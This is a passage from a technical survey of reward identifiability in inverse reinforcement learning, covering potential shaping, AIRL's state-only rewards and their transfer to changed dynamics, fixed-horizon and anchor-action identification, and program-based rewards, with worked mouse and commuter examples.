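Shaping also leaves softly optimal behaviour unchanged. Kang proves this by showing that shaping lowers the soft action value of every action in a state by the same number, $\Phi(s)$, so the soft choice probabilities stay the same.

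### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues go further and describe all the rewards that explain a softly optimal policy in a known environment. Their Theorem 1 starts from a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, a discount factor below 1 and a known $\lambda$. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the softly optimal policy and $v$ its value function:

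$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

No other reward works, because if $V = v$, the soft advantage $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals the reward plus the discounted average of $v$ at the next state, minus $v(s)$. Solving this equation for the reward gives the formula.

The proof must also show that this reward really produces the value function $v$. Let $V$ be the true soft value function under $f$, and let $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ measure how far it is from $v$. Substituting $f$ into the soft Bellman equation gives

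$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

At the state where $g$ is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at least $e^{\gamma \min g}$, so $\min g \ge \gamma \min g$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, $\min g$ cannot be negative. By the same argument at the state where $g$ is largest, $\max g$ cannot be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere, $V$ equals $v$, and the softly optimal policy is $\pi$.

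The policy therefore contains no information about the value function. Any $v$ is possible, and each one comes with its own reward.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward table has $nk$ entries. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a policy has only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ overall. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state. If every junction offers two turns, half of the information in the reward table is missing. On the Google Maps road network described earlier, about 200 million numbers would be free. One of the $n$ numbers is harmless, because raising $v$ by $c$ in every state only adds the constant $(1-\gamma)c$ to the reward. The others change which states and actions the person appears to like.

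According to Kang, economists had this result much earlier. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in a dynamic discrete choice model, they differ only by a state-dependent potential.

### A mouse with two levers

Imagine a mouse in a box with two chambers, numbered 0 and 1, and two levers in each. Pressing lever 0 always takes the mouse to chamber 0, and pressing lever 1 always takes it to chamber 1. In both chambers the mouse presses lever 0 a quarter of the time and lever 1 three quarters of the time. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

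With $v = (0, 0)$, the formula gives a reward of $\ln 0.25 = -1.386$ for lever 0 and $\ln 0.75 = -0.288$ for lever 1 in both chambers, so this mouse prefers lever 1 and has no preference between the chambers.

With $v = (0, 2)$, chamber 1 is worth 2 more than chamber 0. In chamber 0, the reward is still −1.386 for lever 0 and is $-0.288 + 0 - 0.5 \times 2 = -1.288$ for lever 1. In chamber 1, the rewards are $-1.386 + 2 - 0 = 0.614$ and $-0.288 + 2 - 1 = 0.712$. A mouse with these rewards likes being in chamber 1 and only slightly prefers lever 1.

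We can check that the second reward produces the same behaviour by adding the discounted value of the next chamber to each reward. In chamber 0 the action values are −1.386 and −0.288, whose exponentials are 0.25 and 0.75. They sum to 1, so the value of the chamber is $\ln 1 = 0$, as intended. In chamber 1 the action values are 0.614 and 1.712, whose exponentials are 1.847 and 5.542. These sum to 7.389, which is $e^2$, so the value is 2. The probabilities are again 25% and 75%.

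If we swap the wiring so that lever 0 leads to chamber 1 and lever 1 leads to chamber 0, the mouse's behaviour doesn't change under the first reward, because the mouse only cares about the lever. Under the second, each lever still gives 2 more reward in chamber 1 than in chamber 0, so the value of chamber 1 is still 2 higher. Lever 0 now leads to chamber 1, which adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to its action value. Its advantage over lever 1 becomes $-1.386 + 1 - (-1.288) \approx 0.901$, and the mouse presses it about 71% of the time.

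The table adds two more choices of $v$. Each middle column gives the reward for pressing a lever (L) in a chamber (C).

| $v$ | C0, L0 | C0, L1 | C1, L0 | C1, L1 | Lever 0, original wiring | Lever 0, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.386 | −0.288 | −1.386 | −0.288 | 25% | 25% |
| (0, 2) | −1.386 | −1.288 | 0.614 | 0.712 | 25% | 71% |
| (0, 2.197) | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 25% | 75% |
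| (0, 5) | −1.386 | −2.788 | 3.614 | 2.212 | 25% | 98% |

In the third row the reward depends only on the chamber, and the prediction reverses. In general, if $v = (0, d)$, the predicted share of lever 0 after the swap is $1/(1 + 3e^{-d})$. Varying $d$ gives any share strictly between 0 and 100%, and all these rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly. To narrow the range, the researcher has to restrict what the reward may depend on, or watch the mouse under different wiring.

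### One environment or all of them

The two mice's rewards differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved preserves optimal policies in every environment. The mice still behave differently after the swap because of what happens to the added reward when the dynamics change.

In the 1999 result, the extra reward depends on the state the mouse reaches. Suppose we add $v(s) - \gamma v(s')$ to the first reward, with $v = (0, 2)$, which is shaping with the potential $-v$. With the original wiring, pressing lever 0 in chamber 0 adds nothing. After the swap, the same press leads to chamber 1 and adds $0 - 0.5 \times 2 = -1$. With the extra reward recalculated, the shaped reward still predicts that the mouse presses lever 0 a quarter of the time.

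Theorem 1 instead describes rewards as a table of states and actions for one fixed environment. The formula uses the original wiring to determine the next state, but the table doesn't record that state. When the wiring changes, the reward for lever 0 still includes an adjustment that was correct only when the lever led to chamber 0.

Ng and colleagues looked for changes to a reward that preserve optimal behaviour under all dynamics, while Cao and colleagues looked for every reward that explains one policy under one set of dynamics. A learning algorithm with data from a single environment faces the second problem, and the rewards that explain the policy are only certain to be interchangeable in that environment.

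### What each type of policy leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. This reveals another kind of ambiguity, called *S′-redistribution*, in which the reward changes but its average for every state and action stays the same. For example, a higher reward for one outcome of an action can be offset by a lower reward for another. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value, because it never contributes to the average. In the mouse's box, pressing lever 0 cannot lead to chamber 1 until someone swaps the wiring, so the reward for that transition could be anything.

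*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which changes to the reward leave the policy the same under each of three behavioural models. The first is a perfectly optimal policy. The second is a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its ordinary optimal action value, as in the choice rule that QVIRL assumes. The third is the maximum-causal-entropy policy, also known as soft optimality.

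| Observed policy | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | Can it rank all other policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, showing every tied best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | No, unless there is only one state with two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |

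For the optimal policy, the permitted changes amount to choosing any new value function $\psi$ and then any reward $R_2$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions and only for those. Nothing limits how far below $\psi(s)$ the other actions may fall. A driver who never makes a mistake reveals that the town route is worse than the ring road, but not whether it is slightly worse or terrible. A softly optimal driver reveals the difference by how often they take the town route. Imperfect behaviour is therefore more informative than perfect behaviour, provided that the researcher has the right model of the imperfections.

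An optimal policy can reveal even less than the table suggests. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always picks the same one, an observer can't tell that the other was just as good. Skalse and Abate prove that such a policy doesn't even determine the full set of optimal policies.

For the two noisy models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate show that this guarantee fails when the dynamics change. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest possible difference. Whatever policy the demonstrator follows, some pairs of rewards that fit it equally well differ by 1 under the new dynamics, even if the dynamics changed only slightly and in a single state.

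A small change in the environment can make rewards that fit the same behaviour disagree. Suppose a commuter can take a ferry that sails on 90% of days. Add 1,000 to the reward for taking it when it sails, and subtract 9,000 when the operator cancels it. On average this adds $0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 0.1 \times 9{,}000 = 0$, so the commuter's behaviour doesn't change. If the cancellation rate rises from 10% to 11%, the average becomes −100, and the commuter avoids the ferry. If the signs of both adjustments are reversed, the average becomes +100, and the commuter goes out of their way to take it. Both rewards fit the original behaviour, and larger adjustments can make their disagreement arbitrarily large.

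The same failure occurs when the discount factor changes, as long as the choice of action affects the next state somewhere. In the mouse's box with the original wiring, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the first mouse at 25% but lowers the second to 21%.

These theorems concern the worst pair among all the rewards that fit. Few people would believe that a cancelled ferry has a reward of −9,000 for a commuter when everything else has a reward of about −1, and a method that penalises rewards of large magnitude would not produce such a value. But the mouse's rewards conflict even though none is extreme.

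### Unvisited states and short records

This all assumes that the researcher knows the complete policy, but recorded trips show only what the driver did on the roads they used. Amin and Singh point out that such records give a partial policy, and that a reward fits them if the missing choices can be filled in so that the whole policy is optimal under that reward. With three unvisited junctions and three possible turns at each, there are 27 ways to complete the policy, and each may be optimal under a different set of rewards.

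Nobody can learn the reward of a state that the demonstrator cannot reach. Cao and colleagues add a less obvious case, a state that the demonstrator leaves at once and never returns to. If every trip starts from a driveway and no trip passes through it again, the reward for being in the driveway could be any number, because it is the same whatever the driver does next.

When the driver could have used a road but never did, some methods treat its absence as evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard way of doing this, which requires every unvisited state-action pair to fall short of the best choice by at least a fixed margin $\delta$:

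$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - r(s,a) \ge \delta.$$

This excludes a constant reward, under which all actions are equally good. The paper extends the rule to several imperfect demonstrators by applying the margin only to pairs that none of them visited. The margin is still an assumption. A driver may avoid a street because it is a little slower, because it is dangerous, or because they don't know it exists, but the same margin $\delta$ applies in all three cases.

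A short record also gives imprecise probabilities. If a driver passes a junction 20 times and never turns left, the true probability of a left turn could plausibly be as high as 14%. With $\lambda = 1$, the soft advantage of turning left could be about −2 or any lower value. After 2,000 passes without a left turn, the upper limit falls to about −6.5, but there is still no lower limit.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features. It proves that the squared error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. The gap between the predicted and true distributions of trajectories, in excess of the smallest gap the features allow, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds on how well such methods fit behaviour shrank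 only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the paper measures the error in the weights by its effect on behaviour. An error that doesn't affect behaviour counts as zero, so the bound can approach zero while the learned reward remains far from the true one.

### Continuous spaces

Theorem 1 covers environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes robot arms and most other physical systems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous ones. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting, where the reward may change from step to step. Shaping then takes the form

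$$u_t(s,a) = \psi_t(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad \psi_{T+1} = 0,$$

with a separate potential $\psi_t$ for each step. They prove that adding some $h$ to the reward leaves the distribution of softly optimal trajectories unchanged exactly when $h$ is the sum of a shaping term and a change confined to state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

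In a continuous space, any exact combination of joint angles has probability zero, so the reward there can be anything. This is harmless for single points, because a robot will almost never hit those exact angles. Larger regions with probability zero, such as positions that the arm cannot reach from its usual starting point, are a problem. These regions depend on the dynamics and the starting position but not on the reward, because a softly optimal demonstrator gives some probability to every available action. A new starting point could therefore take the robot into regions where the learned reward is arbitrary.

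### The flexibility of neural networks

The rewards a model can represent determine how much of this ambiguity affects the learned reward. Suppose a researcher models the mouse's reward with a single feature, whether it presses lever 1. Only one weight fits the behaviour, $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, but this is only because the researcher assumed that the mouse doesn't care about the chambers.

Now add a second feature, whether the mouse is in chamber 1. If $w_1$ is the weight on the lever and $w_2$ the weight on the chamber, every pair that satisfies

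$$w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1.099$$

fits perfectly. Two reasonable features are enough to bring back the full range of predictions about the swapped wiring. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general rule for weighted sums: behaviour cannot reveal a change in the weights if the reward it adds gives no visited action an advantage over another. They also show that these undetectable changes are the same whatever the true weights are. A researcher who knows the dynamics can therefore calculate which combinations of features are impossible to learn before collecting any data.

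A large neural network that receives the full state and action as input can represent, or closely approximate, every reward in Theorem 1. This flexibility let Wulfmeier and colleagues recover rewards that no weighted sum of the given features could express, but it also means that the network rules out none of the rewards in the theorem. Its starting weights, the penalties in its objective and the details of training determine which one it learns.

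Even in the model with two features, this choice can depend on details unrelated to the mouse, such as the number the researcher uses to record a chamber. Among all the weights that fit perfectly, a penalty on squared weights selects $w_1 = 0.88$ and $w_2 = 0.44$, which predicts that the mouse will press lever 0 34% of the time after the swap. If the researcher records chamber 1 as 10 instead of 1, the same penalty selects a different reward, and the prediction becomes 73%.

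## Which assumptions about the reward make it recoverable from one environment?

A softly optimal policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, and more data from the same environment cannot determine it. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the reward, such as that it does not depend on the action or that its value for one action is already known. The observed behaviour may contradict some of these assumptions, but others are consistent with any behaviour.

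### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the mouse with two levers cares only about which chamber it is in. Both levers then earn the same immediate reward in a given chamber, so any preference between them must come from where they lead. The mouse presses lever 1 three times as often as lever 0, so the action values differ by $\ln 3 = 1.099$. Lever 1 leads to chamber 1 and the discount factor is 0.5, so chamber 1 must be worth $1.099/0.5 = 2.197$ more than chamber 0. Only one of the four rewards considered earlier fits, and the reward is determined up to an added constant.

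Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Pick any action $a_0$ for comparison. A state-only reward explains a policy exactly when some function $v$ satisfies

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s')$$

for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this makes $n(k-1)$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so many policies have no solution. If the mouse pressed lever 1 75% of the time in chamber 0 but 60% of the time in chamber 1, the first figure would require a value difference of 2.197 and the second a difference of 0.811. No state-only reward could explain such a mouse. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution in such cases, here a difference of 1.504, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

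Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption right. A mouse that likes lever 1 and is indifferent to the chambers also passes it, and the researcher would wrongly predict that the mouse switches to lever 0 when someone swaps the wiring.

### Splitting the discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) normally ends with the demonstrator's soft advantage instead of the reward. Fu and colleagues try to separate the two by building the discriminator's function $f$ from two parts:

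$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The part $g$ takes only the current state as input. The part $h$ is a potential, which can absorb the effect of later rewards. After training, the researcher keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$.

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, under certain conditions. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, the soft advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Setting $f$ equal to it and moving terms around gives

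$$\big[g(s) - h(s)\big] - \big[r(s) - V(s)\big] = \gamma\,\big[V(s') - h(s')\big].$$

The left-hand side doesn't involve the next state, so if a state can lead to two different next states, $V - h$ must be the same at both. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When all states are linked, $V - h$ is the same number $c$ everywhere. Substituting this back gives $g(s) = r(s) - (1-\gamma)c$, which is the true reward minus a constant.

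The proof therefore needs deterministic dynamics, linked states and a true reward that does not depend on actions. It also assumes that training has found the correct $f$, which alternating between discriminator and policy updates does not guarantee.

Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that produces the right behaviour under all possible dynamics must be state-only too.

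### When states are not linked

A commuter leaves home every morning for either the office or a café, and returns home every evening. The office and the café are linked because home leads to both. Home is linked to neither because the office and the café lead only to home.

Let $\gamma = 0.9$ for each half-day and $\lambda = 1$. If the office is worth 1 and home and the café are worth 0, the commuter chooses the office over the café on 71% of mornings. Adding 9 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 10 from the reward for being at the office or the café leaves that percentage unchanged. Each morning at home brings 9 more, and the next half-day brings 10 less, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel.

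These rewards disagree once the employer allows people to stay at home.

| Home | Office | Café | Office mornings before the change | Mornings at home after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 71% | 40% |
| 9 | −9 | −10 | 71% | almost 100% |
| −9 | 11 | 10 | 71% | almost 0% |

All three rewards depend only on the state. If the original records had included some days at home, home would have led to all three places, which would have linked all the states. Cao and colleagues show that linking fails exactly when the environment has this kind of rigid timing, where the person enters some group of states, smaller than the whole, if and only if they were in a particular group one step earlier.

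Random transitions add another difficulty. Fu and colleagues count two states as linked if one state can reach both with positive probability, and Cao and colleagues object that this leaves the role of the actions unclear. Suppose a mouse moves between three rooms, each with two levers. One lever takes it to room A, and the other takes it to B or C with equal probability. Every pair of rooms is linked under Fu and colleagues' definition. But the mouse can never choose between B and C, so raising the reward of C by 1 and lowering that of B by 1 has no effect on its behaviour. If a third lever that always leads to C is added later, the original and altered rewards will predict different choices.

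The corrected condition is that only constant functions $v$ make the right-hand side of the earlier equation zero for every state and action. When transitions are deterministic, this condition is equivalent to linking. When transitions are random, linking is still enough if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The three rooms fail this requirement because they have two levers but three possible destinations.

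### Tests in changed environments

Fu and colleagues tested the split by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. As in their other experiments, the demonstrators were artificial.

Fu and colleagues' smallest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when $g$ could depend only on the state, but returned a shaped advantage when $g$ could also depend on the action. They then replaced the transition probabilities. A policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal in the new problem, whereas one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random actions. Their theorem for deterministic dynamics does not cover these problems, but the corrected condition very probably holds in them, since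 4 actions give 48 equations for 16 unknown values.

In the next test, a moving point had to reach a goal in a maze. During training, a wall forced the point to pass on the left, but in the test it had to pass on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

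| What they carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy from generative adversarial imitation learning | −58.8 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory discriminator, action-dependent | −44.8 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only | −43.4 |
| Reward from AIRL, state-only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward from AIRL, the modified ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, although the original ant ran sideways. The policy copied from the original ant didn't move forward at all. This is good evidence that a learned reward can still work after a change that makes a copied policy useless. But the new policy scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved, and we can't tell from the score whether the learned reward was wrong or just harder to train on. The whole-trajectory discriminator failed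 even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't enough for a method that had trouble learning the original task.

In the maze and ant tasks, AIRL's $g$ was linear and only $h$ was a neural network, so the successful transfers relied on a second restriction.

### The dispute over failed transfers

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) reports that several later implementations of AIRL, published between 2020 and 2022, transferred poorly in some settings. Their developers blamed either the linking condition, which they considered too idealised, or gaps in the proof that training reaches the right reward.

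Zhang and colleagues argue that neither is the cause. They replace the linking condition with a criterion about a single matrix $P$, which holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. With $|S|$ states and $I$ the identity matrix, the criterion is

$$\text{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1.$$

They present this as necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant when the discount factor is close to 1. Since $P$ is usually unknown, they ask how often a random matrix would satisfy the criterion. They draw every row of $P$ from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. When there are many states, exactly one singular value of $P - I$ is zero, and the others are, with high probability, within roughly $|S|^{-1/4}$ of 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with this.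 Large random environments therefore satisfy the criterion by a wide margin.

The criterion is too weak to guarantee a recoverable reward. It holds whenever every state can be reached from every other, which includes the commuter's environment, where very different state-only rewards fit the same behaviour. It can even hold when each state offers only one action, in which case behaviour reveals nothing about what the person wants. The error in the proof involves the equation $(\gamma P - I)f = b$, where $b$ is the difference between the learned and true rewards and $f$ is the potential that separates them. The conclusion that $f$ is constant relies on the solution for $b = 0$, but $b$ is unknown. Averaging over the policy also discards the comparison between actions, which provides the information about the reward.

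The random matrices are also unlike most real environments. Under a flat Dirichlet distribution, every state can lead to every other in one step, whereas a road segment leads to only a few others. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to mazes with a few obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failed transfers on the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy inside AIRL. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from the current policy's trajectories, while *off-policy* algorithms also reuse older ones. Reusing old trajectories saves effort, but correcting for the difference between the old and new policies makes the updates noisier, and they argue that this noise spoils the reward. They recommend learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm and then training the new policy on it with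 an off-policy one.

The experiments support this advice better than the theory does. They covered three pairs of mazes, an ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long, using five random seeds. The recommended combination came close to a policy trained on the true reward in all five cases. Rewards learned with the off-policy algorithm transferred poorly, so the choice of algorithm can ruin a transfer that is otherwise possible. Linking still matters, because no algorithm could have told the commuter's rewards apart.

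### Tasks with a known end

Another way to separate immediate from later rewards is to watch someone as a deadline approaches. On the last step, no later rewards remain, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward.

Suppose every session in the mouse's box has a fixed number of presses, and the mouse knows when it will end. The four earlier rewards predict the same behaviour until the final press.

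| Values of chambers 0 and 1 | Lever 0, all earlier presses | Lever 0, last press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 and 2 | 25% | 48% |
| 0 and 2.197 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 and 5 | 25% | 80% |

In the second row, the log-odds in favour of lever 1 fall from 1.099 to 0.099 at the last press. This drop of 1.0 is the discounted advantage of ending up in chamber 1, so dividing it by $\gamma = 0.5$ recovers the value difference of 2. The rewards are then determined up to a constant.

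This argument assumes that the reward for a given press stays the same throughout a session. Cao and colleagues show that the old ambiguity returns if the reward may change from step to step. The researcher must also know the reward for finishing in each chamber. The data requirements also differ because only the last press of each session helps to distinguish these four rewards, so even a very long session provides only one useful press.

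Cao and colleagues prove when a fixed end is enough to recover the reward. Their Theorem 3 shows that recovery is possible only if there is some number of steps after which the person could be in any state. Their Theorem 4 adds a condition on the expected discounted visits to each state. Each sequence of actions produces a list of these visits, one number per state. If $n$ of these lists are linearly independent, where $n$ is the number of states, the policy and the final reward determine the reward up to a constant. If the first condition holds but the second fails, they don't determine it.

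Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for deterministic environments more intuitively. Under soft optimality, the log-probability of a trajectory equals its total reward minus a constant, so behaviour determines the total rewards of all trajectories from the same start, up to that constant. The remaining problem is to recover the individual rewards from these totals, as one might work out the prices of items from several shopping bills.

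The commuter example shows how this can fail. Without discounting, all trajectories of a given length that start at home contain the same number of mornings at home and the same number of half-days elsewhere. Adding 5 to the reward for home and subtracting 5 from the rewards for the office and the café therefore changes every total by the same amount, so the commuter's behaviour can't distinguish the new rewards from the original ones.

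Cycles of different lengths remove this problem. In an example from Cao and colleagues, state A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. A person starting in A can return in two steps, through B, or in three, through C and B. The table shows three trajectories of seven states each.

| Trajectory | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
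| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose for simplicity that the reward r depends only on the state. The second total minus the first gives r(B) − r(C), and the third minus the first gives r(A) + r(B) − 2r(C). Together, these two results determine the difference in reward between any two states. If the task never ended, the same environment would not determine a state-only reward, because A is not linked to the other states.

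The lengths of the two cycles must be *coprime*, meaning no whole number above 1 divides both. Combinations of two such cycles can produce every sufficiently large trajectory length. A person can then reach any state at the same final step by different routes, which makes the visits vary enough. If the two cycles have lengths $R$ and $R'$ and every state is within $d$ steps of the start, Cao and colleagues prove that $d + RR'$ steps are enough. In the example, this is $1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. If the person can stay put in the starting state, $d + 1$ steps are enough.

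For deterministic environments in which each state-action pair can lead to every other, Kim and colleagues prove that some horizon is long enough to recover the reward if and only if the cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. They therefore suggest that a neuroscientist studying what mice want should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

The method can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the person does. If one state is worth 10 more than the others, a softly optimal person still picks actions at random, as they would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extend their result to random environments only when people have enough actions to control where they go.

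### Checking an environment before collecting data

Whether a reward is recoverable under these assumptions depends on the dynamics, the horizon and the starting state, so a researcher who knows all three can test for recoverability in advance. The number of calculations needed to check the visit lists in Cao and colleagues' theorem grows exponentially with the horizon. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that takes only polynomial time.

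For a task with a fixed end, they write down the soft Bellman relation for every step, state and action that the person could reach:

$$\lambda \log \pi_t(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s).$$

These equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. The test finds all changes to the unknowns that leave every left-hand side the same. The reward is recoverable if these changes can only add the same constant to every reward.

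Shehab and colleagues applied this test to a 5-by-5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps. Moves succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent went to a random neighbouring cell or stayed put. The grid passed. It failed when the agent could no longer stay put, because if the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes the colour the agent is on, which creates the same rigid timing as the commuter's days. Two grids with barriers also failed. In one, the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but never re-enter, and the rewards in the strip could change without affecting behaviour.

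Prior knowledge about the reward can make it recoverable from one environment. Shehab and colleagues took a grid where recovery had failed, added a burger joint and a charging station, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to the two. The reward became recoverable up to a constant in all four placements they present, and in three of them the constant was determined too. The constant can remain undetermined only if some weighted sum of the features has the same nonzero value in every state. For example, the distances to two opposite corners of this grid always sum to 8.

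The same approach can handle people whose preferences change during a task, if we assume the changes are rare. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay work backwards from the end of the task and extend each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes, but the person's preferences may have changed more often. When several rewards explain the same period, the algorithm picks one of them.

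### Fixing the reward of one action

To obtain a unique reward, economists usually rely on an anchor action, often with its reward set to zero in every state. Kang traces this assumption to Magnac and Thesmar. If the anchor action is $a_0$ and its assumed reward in state $s$ is $k(s)$, Cao and colleagues' formula for rewards becomes a set of equations for the value function:

$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0)\,v(s') = k(s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

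There is one equation for each unknown, and the solution is unique when $\gamma$ is below 1. The value function then determines the rewards of all the other actions exactly, with no free constant.

For the mouse, setting the reward for lever 0 to zero in both chambers gives each chamber a value of 2.773 and lever 1 a reward of 1.099. The mouse appears not to care about the chambers because setting both rewards to zero assumes that pressing lever 0 is equally pleasant in each. If chamber 1 is really nicer by 2, as in the second row of the last-press table, the mouse will press lever 0 with 71% probability after the wiring changes, while the normalised reward predicts 25%.

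We can calculate how a mistake spreads. Let $e(s)$ be the assumed reward of the anchor action minus its true reward, and let $\delta(s)$ be the discounted total of these errors for someone who starts in $s$ and always takes the anchor action. The learned reward for any action $a$ is then wrong by

$$\delta(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\delta(s').$$

If the error $e$ is the same in every state and the task never ends, this expression equals $e$ for every action, so the whole reward shifts by a harmless constant. An error that differs between states distorts the other rewards, as does a constant error in a task that people can end. In the earlier physician example, waiting is the anchor action and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An error of −1 per visit adds up to −10 for a physician who waits forever, while treatment ends the record, so no further errors accumulate. This is why lowering the assumed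 reward for waiting by 1 lowered the inferred reward for treating by 10.

Behaviour in the same environment cannot reveal such a mistake, though it can sometimes reveal that the reward is not state-only. Fixing one action's reward is more convincing when someone can measure that reward independently, as with the price of a new bus engine. But the price is in dollars and the learned reward is in units of $\lambda$, so the researcher also has to know how much a dollar matters to the manager.

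### Rewards as short programs

A researcher might instead assume that the reward is simple. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a short Python program that takes a state and returns a number. A large language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a first set of programs, which an evolutionary search then improves. In each round, the language model revises a program after being shown states that the program scored wrongly. The search keeps the programs that best separate demonstrated states from other states. A policy trained on the best program then produces new trajectories, which the search uses as further examples of undemonstrated behaviour.

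Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE with two language models on simulated walking robots, among other tasks. The search needed about 2,000 language model calls per task. On the ant, policies trained on GRACE's programs scored 5,707 and 6,085, compared with 4,308 for AIRL with 200 demonstrations and 6,239 for a policy trained on the true reward. On the humanoid, AIRL scored 6,512, higher than GRACE's 5,809 and 5,921. These scores show that short programs can describe such tasks well enough to train a good policy, but they don't show whether the rewards are correct.

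Sapora and colleagues say that they use AIRL's loss to ensure transferable rewards, but their discriminator formula contains only the program's reward and the policy's probability. It has no potential $h$ to absorb the value of later states, so the theorem of Fu and colleagues does not apply to it. GRACE adds a preference for rewards that a language model can write down compactly, which the paper describes as implicit regularisation.

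A preference for rewards that can be written as short programs could rule out many of the rewards that fit. A shaped reward for a driver contains a separate adjustment for every road segment, so its program would need a long table, while a reward that counts minutes and hills takes one line. A person can also read the program and object to it.

But simplicity doesn't always single out one reward. "Return 1.1 if the mouse presses lever 1" and "return 2.2 if the mouse is in chamber 1" are equally short, and both fit the mouse's behaviour almost perfectly. GRACE would return the second, because its programs receive only the state. A program's length also depends on which variables it can use. If the state recorded the driver's distance from home but not the steepness of the road, a reward for avoiding hills would need a long program, and a false explanation based on distance might be shorter.

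## Does watching the same person in different environments settle the reward?

Rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the dynamics change, so watching the person in both environments can distinguish between those rewards.

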